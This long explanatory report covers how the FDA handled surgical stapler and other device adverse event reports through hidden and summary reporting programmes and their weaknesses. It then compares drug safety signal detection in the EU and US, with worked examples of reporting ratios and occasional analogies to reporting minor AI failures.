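The label a report was filed under still mattered after the exemptions ended. The FDA's *TPLC*, a public page of statistics on each type of device, shows 53 reports under "stapler" for 2021, 109 for 2023 and 1,126 for 2024. The page doesn't include a reason for the tenfold jump, which companies could have caused just by filing under a different code.

Companies filed nearly all of the hidden reports as malfunctions rather than serious injuries. The 110,000 reports included 11,181 serious injuries, according to ECRI Institute's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers*. More than 9,000 of these were already public by March 2018, so the internal database could have held at most about 2,200, or 4% of its stapler reports. Deaths were not eligible for the exemption. But the events filed as malfunctions were not necessarily minor, because companies have to report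 a malfunction only if a repeat would probably cause death or serious injury. In the public malfunction reports on staplers and staples, the most common consequences for patients included bleeding, tissue damage and delays.

Many malfunctions are harmless, but the same misfire may cause a short delay in one operation and heavy bleeding in another. In the 30 clinical studies the FDA reviewed for its 2019 proposal, about 76% of the malfunctions had no major consequence for the patient. The rest led to heavy bleeding, a switch to open surgery, or both.

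### One report for 1,175 injuries

Other FDA exemptions also kept events out of public view. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports organs in the pelvis, faced thousands of lawsuits from injured women. Under a "litigation complaint" exemption, a company could file one public injury report and send the FDA a spreadsheet of the injuries alleged in court. Kaiser Health News found a spreadsheet listing 1,175 patients whose injuries appeared in MAUDE as a single injury report. In 2017, eight mesh makers reported nearly 12,000 injuries to the FDA under this exemption.

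One reason to separate lawsuits from other reports is that lawyers often file many claims at once, years after the events, and a sudden batch could look like a new hazard. But the FDA could have kept 1,175 separate public entries and marked each one as a legal claim. Under the exemption, a reader had to open the report and notice that it was a summary.

The maker of the da Vinci surgical robot received the same exemption in 2013, a few months after researchers at Johns Hopkins University had pointed out how few injuries it was reporting. One of its filings covered about 1,400 alleged injuries, some dating back to 2004.

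Another exemption covered deaths among patients whose devices were tracked in a *registry*, a database of people who receive a particular device, usually run by a medical society. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes a replacement heart valve, used the exemption to report more than 1,800 patient deaths from 2016 onwards, with up to 297 in a single filing. Abbott reported as many as 347 deaths in one filing for a device that repairs leaking heart valves. Both companies said that the exemption prevented duplicates. Abbott explained that the registry removed patients' identities, so the company could not tell whether it had already reported a death. This is a real difficulty, but doctors would have learned more from a public list with a warning about duplicates than from a total. An FDA spokeswoman confirmed that the agency had created the registry exemption without public notice.

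### From the investigation to new rules

The FDA responded to the investigation within a day. On 8 March 2019 it wrote to health care providers about the risks of staplers and announced that a panel of experts would discuss stricter rules. Mulero (2019), in *FDA Flags 41,000 Adverse Event Reports Linked to Surgical Staplers, Staples*, notes that the FDA mentioned in the letter "many more" malfunctions in summary reports, which it was still analysing. The FDA gave the promised count of those reports in late May, in a briefing for the panel.

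Researchers meanwhile asked the FDA to release the data for every exempted device. Gottlieb said in March that he had no immediate plans to do so, although he thought such databases should generally be searchable. But by May the agency was phasing out the programme, as Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events* describes. In June it revoked the last 13 exemptions, which covered dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes. It also posted the reports it had received since 1999. In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren presented the release as part of a wider modernisation. By then the FDA had introduced a successor programme with public summaries.

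The released files hold more than six million records, some of them corrections to earlier ones. Manufacturers had to give the date of the event only for some reports on silicone breast implants, so for other devices a researcher may have only the date the company learned of it. The files also lack the codes for the manufacturer's evaluation and conclusion, although the 2000 guidance required them. Codes for what had happened to the patient were missing for almost three years, until the FDA added them in February 2022. Before then, a researcher could see that a stapler had failed to fire but not whether the patient had bled.

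Staplers had been in Class I, the FDA's lowest risk category, alongside tongue depressors and bandages. Since 1994 manufacturers had been able to sell them without prior FDA review. The panel voted unanimously for a higher category, and in October 2021 the agency moved staplers for internal use to Class II (*General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers*, 2021). Manufacturers now need FDA clearance before they sell a new model. They must test how well the staples form and hold, check that surgeons can use the device correctly, and warn against stapling the aorta.

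### Secrecy, format or inattention?

The FDA defended the programme throughout. Its spokeswoman said that the exemptions had made reviews more efficient "without sacrificing the quality". Shuren argued that the events were well known and often already described on product labels, and that reviewers could spend the time saved on new hazards. This is a reasonable defence of the format, because a reviewer could spot an unusual rise in reports about one model more easily from coded lines than from ten thousand written accounts. But it doesn't justify keeping those lines from surgeons such as Kwazneski, who hadn't known about the problem.

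Secrecy also distorted comparisons between companies, so one that reported every malfunction publicly could lose business to one that did not. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, used the exemptions until July 2017, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it never had. A hospital that compared the two in MAUDE would have seen Ethicon's malfunctions but only some of Medtronic's. A former device company manager told Kaiser Health News that sales representatives could print out the public reports on a competitor's product and offer their own product as a replacement.

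The effect of the secrecy on patients is harder to establish. Surgeons could still have found thousands of cases by searching the public reports for "staple". The ECRI Institute had put staplers on its annual list of the top ten technology hazards in 2010 and 2017, although its experts did not know about the internal database. Publishing the internal reports would have made the problem more obvious, but there is no evidence on how many surgeons would have changed their practice.

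Inattention explains more of the FDA's own delay, because the agency could have acted much sooner on public evidence. The law allows only publicly available evidence in a reclassification, so the FDA based its 2019 proposal on public reports, recalls and published studies. The internal reports could not have supported the case while they remained unpublished, and the agency did not need them. Its public reports already included 366 deaths, and it had received 168 recalls of staplers and staples since late 2002. Brown had raised concerns about stapler deaths 15 years before the proposal.

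It is unclear how far journalists forced the FDA to act. The agency's count of public reports stopped at March 2018, which suggests that its analysis began well before the investigation appeared. Staplers lost their eligibility for the programme in February 2019, but Kaiser Health News had been requesting records since the previous September. *FDA reclassifies surgical staplers, staples*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, credits both the agency's review and the press coverage.

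The format probably mattered least in this case, because everyone involved already knew that staplers could jam. The format's main weakness was that it revealed little about causes. The ECRI Institute says that in most of the cases it investigates, the stapler works as intended and the harm comes from using it on tissue that is too thick or too thin, or from clamping it onto a clip or another instrument. In the FDA's public reports, use error was a contributing factor in only 11 of the 366 deaths. Neither source shows the true share of harm that involves use error, because the ECRI Institute mostly investigates serious accidents and manufacturers often lack the facts. An itemized report might record that a clip was in the way, if somebody had noticed it. The released lines also omit the hospital, so a researcher cannot use them to check whether failures rose where surgeons had just switched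 to an unfamiliar brand, which the ECRI Institute considers a common factor.

The FDA warns that these reports, public or internal, cannot establish how often a device fails or prove that it caused the reported event. According to Kaiser Health News' *FDA Announces Sweeping Plan To Review Safety Of Surgical Staplers*, Medtronic's public reports on staples rose from about 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. The company's exemption ended between those years, so the increase is not evidence that the staples got worse.

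Clinical studies can measure how often staplers malfunction, because researchers also count the operations in which nothing goes wrong. In the 30 studies that the FDA reviewed, malfunctions affected between 0% and 19.2% of patients, with a median of 1.8%. Some members of the 2019 panel wanted a registry, which could have tracked stapler performance continuously, but others doubted that the data would be useful. The FDA decided not to require one.

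## Did public summaries fix the problem?

In August 2018 the FDA launched the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, which lets a manufacturer send one report about many similar malfunctions. Each report includes a written account, unlike the coded lines in the earlier hidden database, and anyone can read it in MAUDE. The programme therefore ended the secrecy for the malfunctions it covers. But it relies on companies to count, classify and report their own events on time, and researchers have found errors in all three.

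### How a summary reaches MAUDE

In 2016, about two-thirds of the reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA were of malfunctions (577,316 of 857,484). The agency had agreed to simplify this reporting as part of a deal with the industry on the fees that device companies pay.

A company can start filing summaries without applying if its device's *product code*, the FDA's label for a type of device, is on a public list. The FDA reviewed every product code for this list, whatever the risk class, so implants and other high-risk devices can qualify. A new product code is normally ineligible for two years, because the agency wants prompt and detailed reports while a type of device is unfamiliar. The wait does not apply to a new model of an established type.

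After each quarter, the company sorts its malfunctions by brand, model and problem code and writes one report for each combination. If it sells two pump models, and some pumps of each model had blank screens while others leaked, it files four reports. The FDA expects the most specific code that fits, such as "insulation issue" rather than "electrical issue".

The report must open with the number of events, in a fixed sentence with computer-readable tags around the number. After that come a detailed description of the malfunctions and the results of the company's investigation. Here is an invented example for a pump that delivers drugs into a vein:

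> This report summarizes 40 malfunction events. The screen went blank while the pump was running, but the pump continued to deliver the drug. Hospitals returned 25 of the 40 pumps. In 22 of them we found a loose display cable, and we now glue the connector in place. None of the pumps was a single-use device.

A reader learns the probable cause, which the coded lines on staplers could not convey. But the required fields do not include the dates or locations of the events. If 35 of the 40 screens failed in the last week of the quarter, or at one hospital, the company could leave that out. The company should still have these details, because it must keep a file on every event.

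Deaths and serious injuries never qualify for a summary. If the company later learns that one of the 40 blank screens led to a serious injury, it has 30 days to file an individual report. At the same time, it must correct the summary to 39 events so the total across both reports stays at 40.

### What the pilot did not test

The FDA had tested the format in a pilot that it announced in 2015. The participating companies filed over 87% fewer reports, with each summary replacing about eight individual reports on average. The FDA concluded that the summaries preserved the essential context and made reviews more efficient. It also found that both large and small firms could use the format, and that the agency could share the reports more easily with the public.

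The FDA did not report whether reviewers who worked from summaries noticed new hazards as quickly as those who worked from individual reports. The companies in the pilot were volunteers and may have been more careful than those that joined later. The pilot also excluded high-risk devices, permanent implants and devices that keep patients alive, some of which can qualify for the full programme. It therefore could not support the broad claim in the FDA's 2018 order that quarterly summaries will be "as effective" as the existing rules for identifying safety problems.

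The expected reduction in paperwork may not have happened either. The FDA predicted that companies would bundle 90% of their malfunctions, cutting malfunction reports from about 577,000 a year to about 125,000. But BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study in *The BMJ* by the health researcher Alexander Everhart and colleagues that included 2,866,693 malfunction reports from September 2019 to December 2022, or about 860,000 a year. Perhaps few companies used summaries, or perhaps malfunctions increased by enough to outweigh the reduction from summaries.

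### Five ways back to individual reports

The FDA attached five conditions to the programme, each of which requires a company to report some malfunctions one by one again:

| What happens | What the company must report individually | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| The company files an urgent five-day report, because it must act to prevent substantial harm to public health | Later malfunctions of the same kind, until the FDA is satisfied with the remedy | A remedy that fails without the FDA noticing |
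| The company recalls a device because of a risk to health | Malfunctions of the kind that led to the recall, until the recall ends | A recall that does not work, or that the FDA has rated as less serious than it is |
| The FDA finds a public health issue | Malfunctions of the devices that the FDA names, until it gives notice | Slow or thin information about a known danger |
| The FDA excludes a manufacturer, for example for breaking the reporting rules | The manufacturer's malfunctions, until the FDA readmits it | Summaries from a company that the FDA cannot trust |
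| A new type of malfunction occurs in a device | The first case | An unfamiliar hazard that disappears into a bundle |

If a recall begins in the middle of a quarter, the company has 30 days to send a summary of the related malfunctions it has already collected, instead of waiting for the quarter to end.

The FDA originally proposed a stricter recall condition that would have applied to every recall, including those for trivial faults, and continued for 90 days after the recall ended. Some commenters argued that this could discourage companies from recalling devices voluntarily. The FDA kept the condition but dropped the 90-day extension and exempted the least serious class of recall.

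The conditions that require individual reports work only if someone recognises the problem. The company decides whether an event is urgent and whether a malfunction is new, and it usually starts the recall. The FDA can demand individual reports, but it first has to notice that something is wrong, perhaps from the summaries alone.

Three commenters asked what counted as a "new type" of malfunction. The FDA replied that the phrase was clear enough and meant a type the manufacturer had not previously reported for that device. This could be hard to judge. If loose cables have already caused blank screens, a blank screen caused by a faulty software update might look like the same malfunction. Even if the company recognises the difference, only the first case needs its own report. If 200 more follow within a month, the FDA may not learn about them until the next quarterly summary.

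### What the public and the industry wanted

The FDA received 24 sets of comments on its proposal. Many of the individual consumers who commented feared that patients and doctors would learn less about malfunctions, including how many there had been. The FDA replied that every summary would give the number of events and a narrative similar to that in an individual report. It conceded that some information would reach MAUDE later, but expected trends to be easier to see.

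One commenter wanted the FDA to publish its list of eligible implants and high-risk devices for comment before letting companies file summaries about them. The agency refused, partly because it had already asked the public which product codes should qualify. This was a weak reason, because the FDA was still working on the list when it asked, so nobody could comment on its actual choices.

Other commenters asked to bundle whole families of products or to use broader problem codes. The FDA refused because devices in the same family can have different components and fail for different reasons. It also rejected requests for short, high-level narratives and for an extra 30 days to prepare each summary.

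The FDA's proposal asked for the range of patients' ages and weights and a breakdown by gender, race and ethnicity, if relevant and available. The final order made these details optional. The FDA still recommends including them if they suggest that a malfunction is more likely to affect a particular group, but a company that doesn't check for such a pattern won't know whether to include them.

### Counting reports instead of malfunctions

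Since one record in MAUDE can now cover one malfunction or a thousand, a researcher who counts records can get the wrong answer. Consider two invented pumps:

| | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|
| **Records in MAUDE** | 500 individual reports | 4 summaries |
| **Malfunctions** | 500 | 2,000 |
| **Pumps in use** | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| **Malfunctions per 100 pumps** | 5 | 2 |

Pump A has 125 times as many records as pump B but a quarter as many malfunctions. Its failure rate is two and a half times that of pump B, which nobody could work out from MAUDE because the database does not include the number of pumps in use.

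The same mistake can make a device appear to improve. If a company switches to summaries and gets the same reduction as the pilot, it will file 87% fewer records even if its devices fail as often as before.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by adding up a MAUDE field called "Number of Events Summarized", but not all of them seem to do so. *National Analysis of Adverse Events Involving Distal Radius Plate Systems*, a study of the metal plates that surgeons use to repair broken wrists, covers MAUDE reports from 2018 to 2024. The researchers merged follow-up reports with the originals and removed duplicates to avoid counting an event twice, but they did not collect the field for the number of events. Unless they took that number from the narratives, a summary of 50 broken plates would have counted the same as a report of one.

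*The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* warns that counts of reports "do not correspond to the counts of events in the world". Its main concern is under-reporting, which adding up the events in each summary would not correct. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* ignores the counts and records only whether each kind of problem had ever appeared in MAUDE for a device. Summaries cannot distort this yes-or-no answer, but it makes a device with one software fault look the same as a device with two thousand.

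Summary reports can even give the wrong number of events. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study of these reports. In 11% of them, the company wrongly stated that there was only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. The problem codes were also often uninformative. Companies chose "without identified device or use problem" in 57% of the reports and "insufficient information" in 38%. A summary report coded "insufficient information" can contain unrelated faults, so sorting its events by problem code does little good.

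According to Kenner, the FDA had allowed summary reporting to continue through exemptions that it never made public. This was possible because the 2018 order still let companies request separate exemptions case by case. Kenner does not say whether the study also covers reports from the 2018 programme, so the error rates in those reports may be different.

### Deaths in the wrong category

A company can put an event in a summary only if it classifies the event as a malfunction, so the programme depends on accurate classification. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021) tested this for deaths, using a language-processing program to search MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms such as "patient expired". The search found 290,141 reports of a possible death or serious injury, of which the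 senders had filed 151,145 as deaths.

The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 reports from other categories, along with selected reports containing 62 terms associated with death. They estimated that the patient had died in 23% of the reports that the program had found outside the "death" category, or about 31,552. Together with the 151,145 in the "death" category, that makes about 182,700 deaths, of which 17% were in the wrong category. The 23% is a share of the reports the program found outside the "death" category, not the share of all deaths that companies misfiled.

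Some of the 31,552 reports may have been in the right category. The FDA wants a report filed as a death only if the sender believes that the device caused the death or may have contributed to it. If a patient with a working pacemaker dies of cancer, a report about the pacemaker's battery is still a malfunction report. But companies must use the "death" category if the cause of death is unknown.

The category can also affect how closely the FDA looks at a report. According to the JAMA Internal Medicine study, "death" is the only category in which the agency routinely reviews every report. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, however, states that the agency reviews every report it receives. Some of these reviews may still be much less thorough than others.

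Summaries would make misfiled deaths harder to find. The researchers found the ones in their study because the narratives mentioned that the patient had died. If a company misjudged one death and included it in a summary of 500 malfunctions, it would have little reason to mention the death in the shared description, so a search for "patient expired" would miss it. Most of the reports in the study predate the programme, so the study does not show how often this has happened.

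Classification matters particularly for devices that use AI. Only malfunctions can go into a summary, and they made up 91% of the events in the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined.

### Reports that arrive late

Companies also control when the FDA learns about an event. For each report, Everhart and colleagues compared the date on which the company said it had learned of the event with the date on which the FDA received the report. The table shows the results for all 4,432,548 reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in their study, as BMJ Group gives them:

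| Time before the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, which opens BMJ Group's announcement, includes the reports without valid dates. About 600,000 reports definitely took more than 30 days. Quarterly summaries could explain some of the reports that took 31 to 180 days, because a company can lawfully file a summary up to four months after it learns of an event. They cannot explain the 402,891 reports that took longer.

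About 401,000 of the late reports concerned malfunctions, and 1,004 concerned deaths. Companies were late with 14% of their malfunction reports and 7% of their death reports. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices.

Schneider (2025) reports in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* that three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps, accounted for a quarter of the total. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company had found events it should have reported when it reviewed two million service records after an inspection in March 2020, and that these were not delayed customer complaints. If so, the company had the information for up to two years without recognising that the events were reportable, which is still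 a serious failure of monitoring.

Late reports often arrived in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 of the late reports in the study, or 7%. Its maker had been sending other reports on time, but it sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device, too late to warn anyone that a recall was needed. In an interview for AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart said that manufacturers might be "sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way". The study could not establish their motives or whether the delays had harmed any patients.

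Everhart and colleagues suggested that the FDA could require companies to state when they learned of an event, and could publish a list of companies with many late reports. They also favoured searching health records and insurance claims for device problems, so that the agency would depend less on companies to report them.

### Faster publication of the same reports

The programme has changed little since 2018. In August 2024 the FDA issued guidance on eligibility and the conditions for summaries. It also made what its *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* calls a "minor, technical modification" to match its current form and event codes. Companies still file one report for each combination of brand, model and problem code.

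The FDA made a bigger change in March 2026, when it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates. It planned to replace MAUDE with AEMS by the end of May. MAUDE was apparently still in use after that, since *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published in mid-July, describes it as updated monthly.

AEMS is meant to publish reports in real time. This would shorten the wait between the FDA receiving a summary and the public seeing it, but not the wait of up to four months before the FDA receives it. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, confirms that the reporting duties have not changed.

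According to the guide, the new system is also expected to chart device reports automatically, as it already does for drugs. Charts would help people spot trends, but if they count reports instead of events, many more people could mistake one for the other. The FDA is also retiring some event codes, so a problem could seem to disappear from a chart when companies start filing it under another code.

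No published study appears to have measured how well the FDA detects signals under the programme. The agency could test this with data it already has. It could bundle individual malfunction reports on devices that were later recalled into quarterly summaries, then ask reviewers who do not know about the recalls to look for problems. Other reviewers would get the original reports. If the reviewers with summaries found the same problems with a delay of only a few weeks, the reduction in paperwork might justify it.

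## What does drug safety monitoring gain from individual reports?

Drug regulators have come closer than device regulators to measuring how useful minor reports are. Since November 2017, companies have had to send the European Union's database an individual report of every suspected side effect they learn of in Europe, even a mild headache. Staff at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the database, later found little difference between what they could detect with and without these minor cases. Individual reports in general matter far more, because regulators find unknown side effects largely by counting how often a given drug and reaction appear in the same report.

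### From a complaint to a warning

A patient who gets a rash from a new drug can tell a doctor, the manufacturer or a regulator. The complaint becomes an *individual case safety report*, an itemized report about one patient. The current US rule, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, lists more than 30 fields for it, including the patient's age, the dose, the lot number, any other drugs the patient took and a short medical narrative. Other fields record whether the reaction stopped when the patient came off the drug and whether it returned when the patient started again. If the rash stopped and then returned, that is strong evidence that the drug caused it, even from one patient.

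The FDA requires each drug report to concern an identifiable patient. Under FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Experience Reporting for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* (1997), a company needs at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event or death. "An elderly woman had anaphylaxis" (a severe allergic reaction) is specific enough to identify a patient, but "some patients got anaphylaxis" is not. The agency returns reports that lack any of the four elements, so a bundled summary of the kind it accepts for devices would not count as a drug report.

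Staff code each account in standard medical terms and look for duplicates. By the end of 2025, the European database, EudraVigilance, held 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Software screens the reports every one, three or six months, depending on the drug, and flags unusual combinations of drug and reaction for reviewers. The reviewers then read the cases to check whether the timing fits and whether another drug or an illness is a more likely cause. If they still suspect the drug, a committee of drug safety experts decides whether to change the product information, warn doctors or keep monitoring.

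In 2025 the EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals, and the committee assessed 60 confirmed ones, including 27 from national regulators. Twenty-six of these 60 led to new product information. Another, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a live vaccine against chikungunya, a viral disease, led to a formal review of the vaccine.

The public can also see some of this material. Since 2017 the EMA's website has offered lists of individual cases as well as totals, and the FDA publishes drug reports through AEMS. US rules bar the release of the names of patients, doctors and hospitals, so regulators can publish records of single events without identifying everyone involved.

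### The proportional reporting ratio

EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, so reviewers use statistics to decide where to look. The simplest method starts from a table with two rows and two columns. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports that name the reaction | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The drug** | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| **All other drugs** | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |
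| **Total** | 220 | 19,980 | 20,200 |

If the drug has nothing to do with the reaction, the reaction should make up about the same share of the drug's reports as of everyone else's. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

PRR = (20 / 200) ÷ (200 / 20,000) = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

The reaction is ten times as common among reports on this drug as among reports on other drugs, but this does not mean that the drug multiplies a patient's risk by ten. The formula doesn't account for how many people take the drug, and a drug with few other side effects can have a high ratio because most of its reports are about that reaction.

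The method doesn't use the number of people taking a drug, which is also its main advantage because regulators often don't know that number. A regulator could compare AI products in the same way without knowing how much people use each one. But it would need reports about many companies' products in one database, with the same codes for the same failures.

Now suppose the regulator receives only the totals: 200 reports for the drug, 220 for the reaction and 20,200 altogether. The number of reports that name both could be anything from 0 to 200:

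| Reports that name both | Share of the drug's reports | Share of other drugs' reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.09% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 200 | 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Separate totals for a drug and a reaction can be the same whether none of the drug's reports mention the reaction or all of them do. No calculation can recover the signal from those totals, just as separate totals for Spanish errors and mobile-app errors could not show how many errors happened in Spanish on the mobile app.

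A regulator could, however, calculate the ratio from a table of counts for every pairing of drug and reaction. The table would support a first screening without whole case reports. *A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking* uses a Chinese database with 1,763 drugs and 877 reactions. Only 37,193 of the about 1.5 million possible pairings occurred.

The table would not show, for example, whether the reaction occurs mainly in older patients, in one batch or in people who also take another drug. The EMA calculates its statistics separately for five regions of the world. PROTECT, a European research project on drug safety methods, found that screening within age and country groups worked better than adjusting one overall figure for those factors, as *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* describes. Coded line records with the right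 fields would allow this regrouping. The written accounts matter when a reviewer has to judge whether the drug caused the reaction.

### How regulators handle small counts

The EMA uses a close relative of the PRR called the *reporting odds ratio*, which divides the reports that name the reaction by those that do not:

(20 / 180) ÷ (200 / 19,800) = 11

The two ratios are nearly the same for reactions that make up a small share of reports. PROTECT concluded that regulators could choose between such measures mainly by which was easiest to use and interpret.

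The threshold for an alarm matters more. Suppose a regulator would expect 0.01 reports of some pairing by chance, and one arrives. That is 100 times the expected number, but it is still only one patient. The EMA therefore raises an alarm only if all of these conditions hold in at least one region:

- at least five reports name the pairing, or three if the drug is under additional monitoring;
- the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the reporting odds ratio is above 1;
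- the reaction is on a list of important medical events.

In the invented example, the interval runs from about 6.8 to 17.8, so the drug would trigger an alarm if the reaction were on the list. A lower threshold would catch some problems earlier but cause more false alarms.

*Bayesian methods* take a different approach to small counts. They start from the assumption that a drug and a reaction are unrelated, and they give that assumption less weight as reports accumulate. One such measure, the *information component*, is the base-2 logarithm of the observed number of reports divided by the expected number. In the example, the expected number is the drug's total times the reaction's total, divided by all reports:

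200 × 220 / 20,200 ≈ 2.2

The 20 observed reports are therefore about 9.2 times the expected number. A common version of the method adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers before dividing, which has less effect as reports accumulate. The adjustment lowers the ratio from 9.2 to 7.7 for the 20 reports, but from 100 to 2.9 for the single surprising report.

### How often the alarms are right

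Researchers test a screening method against a *reference set*, a list of known reactions. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021) used the side effects listed in the product information of drugs with EU-wide approval. When applied to serious reports alone, the method flagged 10.8% of the known reactions (its *sensitivity*), and 13.6% of the alarms it raised matched a known reaction (its *positive predictive value*).

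Sensitivity was low mostly because EudraVigilance had no spontaneous reports for 81% of the reactions in the reference set. The statistical method flagged more than half of the rest. When the researchers limited the reference set to reactions discovered or confirmed after a drug went on sale, the kind the database is meant to detect, sensitivity rose to 25.3%. But only 4.2% of alarms matched a reaction on this shorter list.

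Some of the unmatched alarms could be undiscovered side effects. Two experienced assessors independently reviewed 40 of them, chosen for their high ratios, and found none that deserved further investigation. An alarm can have a cause other than a side effect, such as the illness the drug treats. Reports on an asthma drug will often mention breathlessness because the people who take it have asthma.

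Experience outside these tests also suggests that reviewers discard most alarms. Citeline, a publisher of pharmaceutical news, describes a study of the EMA committee's first six years, from 2012. In that time, regulators assessed 26,000 potential signals and the committee issued 453 recommendations, or about one for every 57 potential signals. Just over half of the recommendations were for label changes.

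Individual reports nevertheless contribute to most of the problems that regulators confirm. EudraVigilance data formed part of the evidence for about 85% of the 60 signals that the committee assessed in 2025. That share would include a signal that first appeared in a medical journal if reviewers later looked up similar cases in EudraVigilance, so it doesn't show how many signals began there. Candore and colleagues cite earlier research that found spontaneous reports contributed to more signals than any other source.

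It is harder to establish how much time the statistics save. The EMA cites a 2010 study by Alvarez and colleagues as evidence that pooling and analysing reports leads to timely detection. The study looked back at known problems to see whether screening could have revealed them earlier. But even if screening had raised an alarm earlier, the warning might not have come earlier, because reviewers would still have had to pick that alarm out from all the others.

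Limited evidence also suggests that a higher ratio means a greater danger. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a comparison of 15 pairings in which the ratios correlated with the relative risks from studies of patients. The researchers chose pairings for which regulators already had good evidence of harm, so the result may not apply to an ordinary new alarm.

Giving more people access to the records did not help much in one European pilot. From February 2018, drug companies could screen EudraVigilance for selected drugs and notify regulators of what they found. By the end of 2025 they had sent 61 stand-alone notifications. Regulators considered 13 of them valid, and only one became a confirmed signal. The EMA and national regulators had already screened the same data, so there may have been little left to find.

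### What Europe and the United States require

A side effect is *serious* in law if it kills the patient or puts their life at risk, leads to a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or is medically important in some comparable way. Everything else is non-serious, including a week of severe nausea. Non-serious reactions are the nearest equivalent in medicine to minor AI failures, and the two systems treat them differently:

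| Reaction | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and not on the label | Individual report within 15 days | Individual report within 15 days |
| Serious and on the label | Individual report within 15 days | Individual report by the periodic deadline |
| Non-serious and not on the label | Individual report within 90 days | Individual report by the periodic deadline |
| Non-serious and on the label | Individual report within 90 days | Individual report by the periodic deadline, or only a count if the FDA grants a waiver |

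In the United States, companies must file periodic safety reports every quarter for the first three years after a drug's approval and once a year after that. A company has 60 days to prepare an annual report, so the FDA may learn of a non-serious reaction to an older drug about 14 months after the company does.

Deciding whether a reaction is already on the label takes some judgement. If the label mentions only hepatitis, a case of hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) still counts as unexpected because it is more severe. A company that overlooks the difference could send an urgent case with the routine ones.

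In 1997, the FDA began encouraging companies to request waivers from submitting individual reports of non-serious reactions already listed on a drug's label. These reports were increasing faster than any other kind. A company with a waiver keeps each case in its own files and must produce it within five days if the FDA asks. For these reactions, its periodic reports list only how many times each one occurred. According to FDA's *Responding to Requests for Waivers of Postmarketing Safety Reporting Requirements* (2022), the agency generally grants these waivers, except for drugs with new active ingredients in their first three years. It routinely refuses to waive individual reports of non-serious reactions that are not on the label.

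This distinction is sensible because one more case of a known, mild reaction is seldom informative. But a count can hide a change in the pattern of cases. Suppose a company reports 400 cases of nausea one year and 412 the next. The FDA would have no reason to ask for the files, even if 150 of the 412 patients had taken tablets from the same faulty batch. The agency recognised this danger in 1997 and refused waivers for vaccines and blood products because their quality can vary between batches.

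Waivers can also distort the ratios. Suppose 100 of the 200 reports in the invented example concern non-serious, labelled reactions, and the company gets a waiver for them. The suspect reaction then accounts for 20 of the 100 reports left in the database, and the PRR doubles to 20, although nothing has changed for patients. A fair comparison with other drugs would have to account for which companies had waivers.

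### What the minor reports added

Reports of non-serious reactions increased sharply under the European rule. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, divided the number of reports by the number of patients with a prescription. Between 2017 and 2018 the rate rose from 5.6 to 12.3 reports per 10,000 patients, while the rate for serious reactions stayed about the same. Non-serious reports from consumers rose 32.5-fold. The most likely cause was the new duty on companies.

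Candore and colleagues tested whether all this paperwork helped. They screened the same database twice, first with serious reports alone and then with every report. For drugs with EU-wide approval the results were:

| | Serious reports only | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarms** | 29,527 | 30,483 |
| **Alarms that matched a known reaction** | 4,028 | 4,143 |
| **Other alarms** | 25,499 | 26,340 |
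| **Sensitivity** | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 13.6% | 13.6% |

With the non-serious reports included, the method found 115 more known reactions but also raised 841 other alarms. Screening the non-serious reports as a separate group did no better, and those reports alone yielded only 26 further known reactions.

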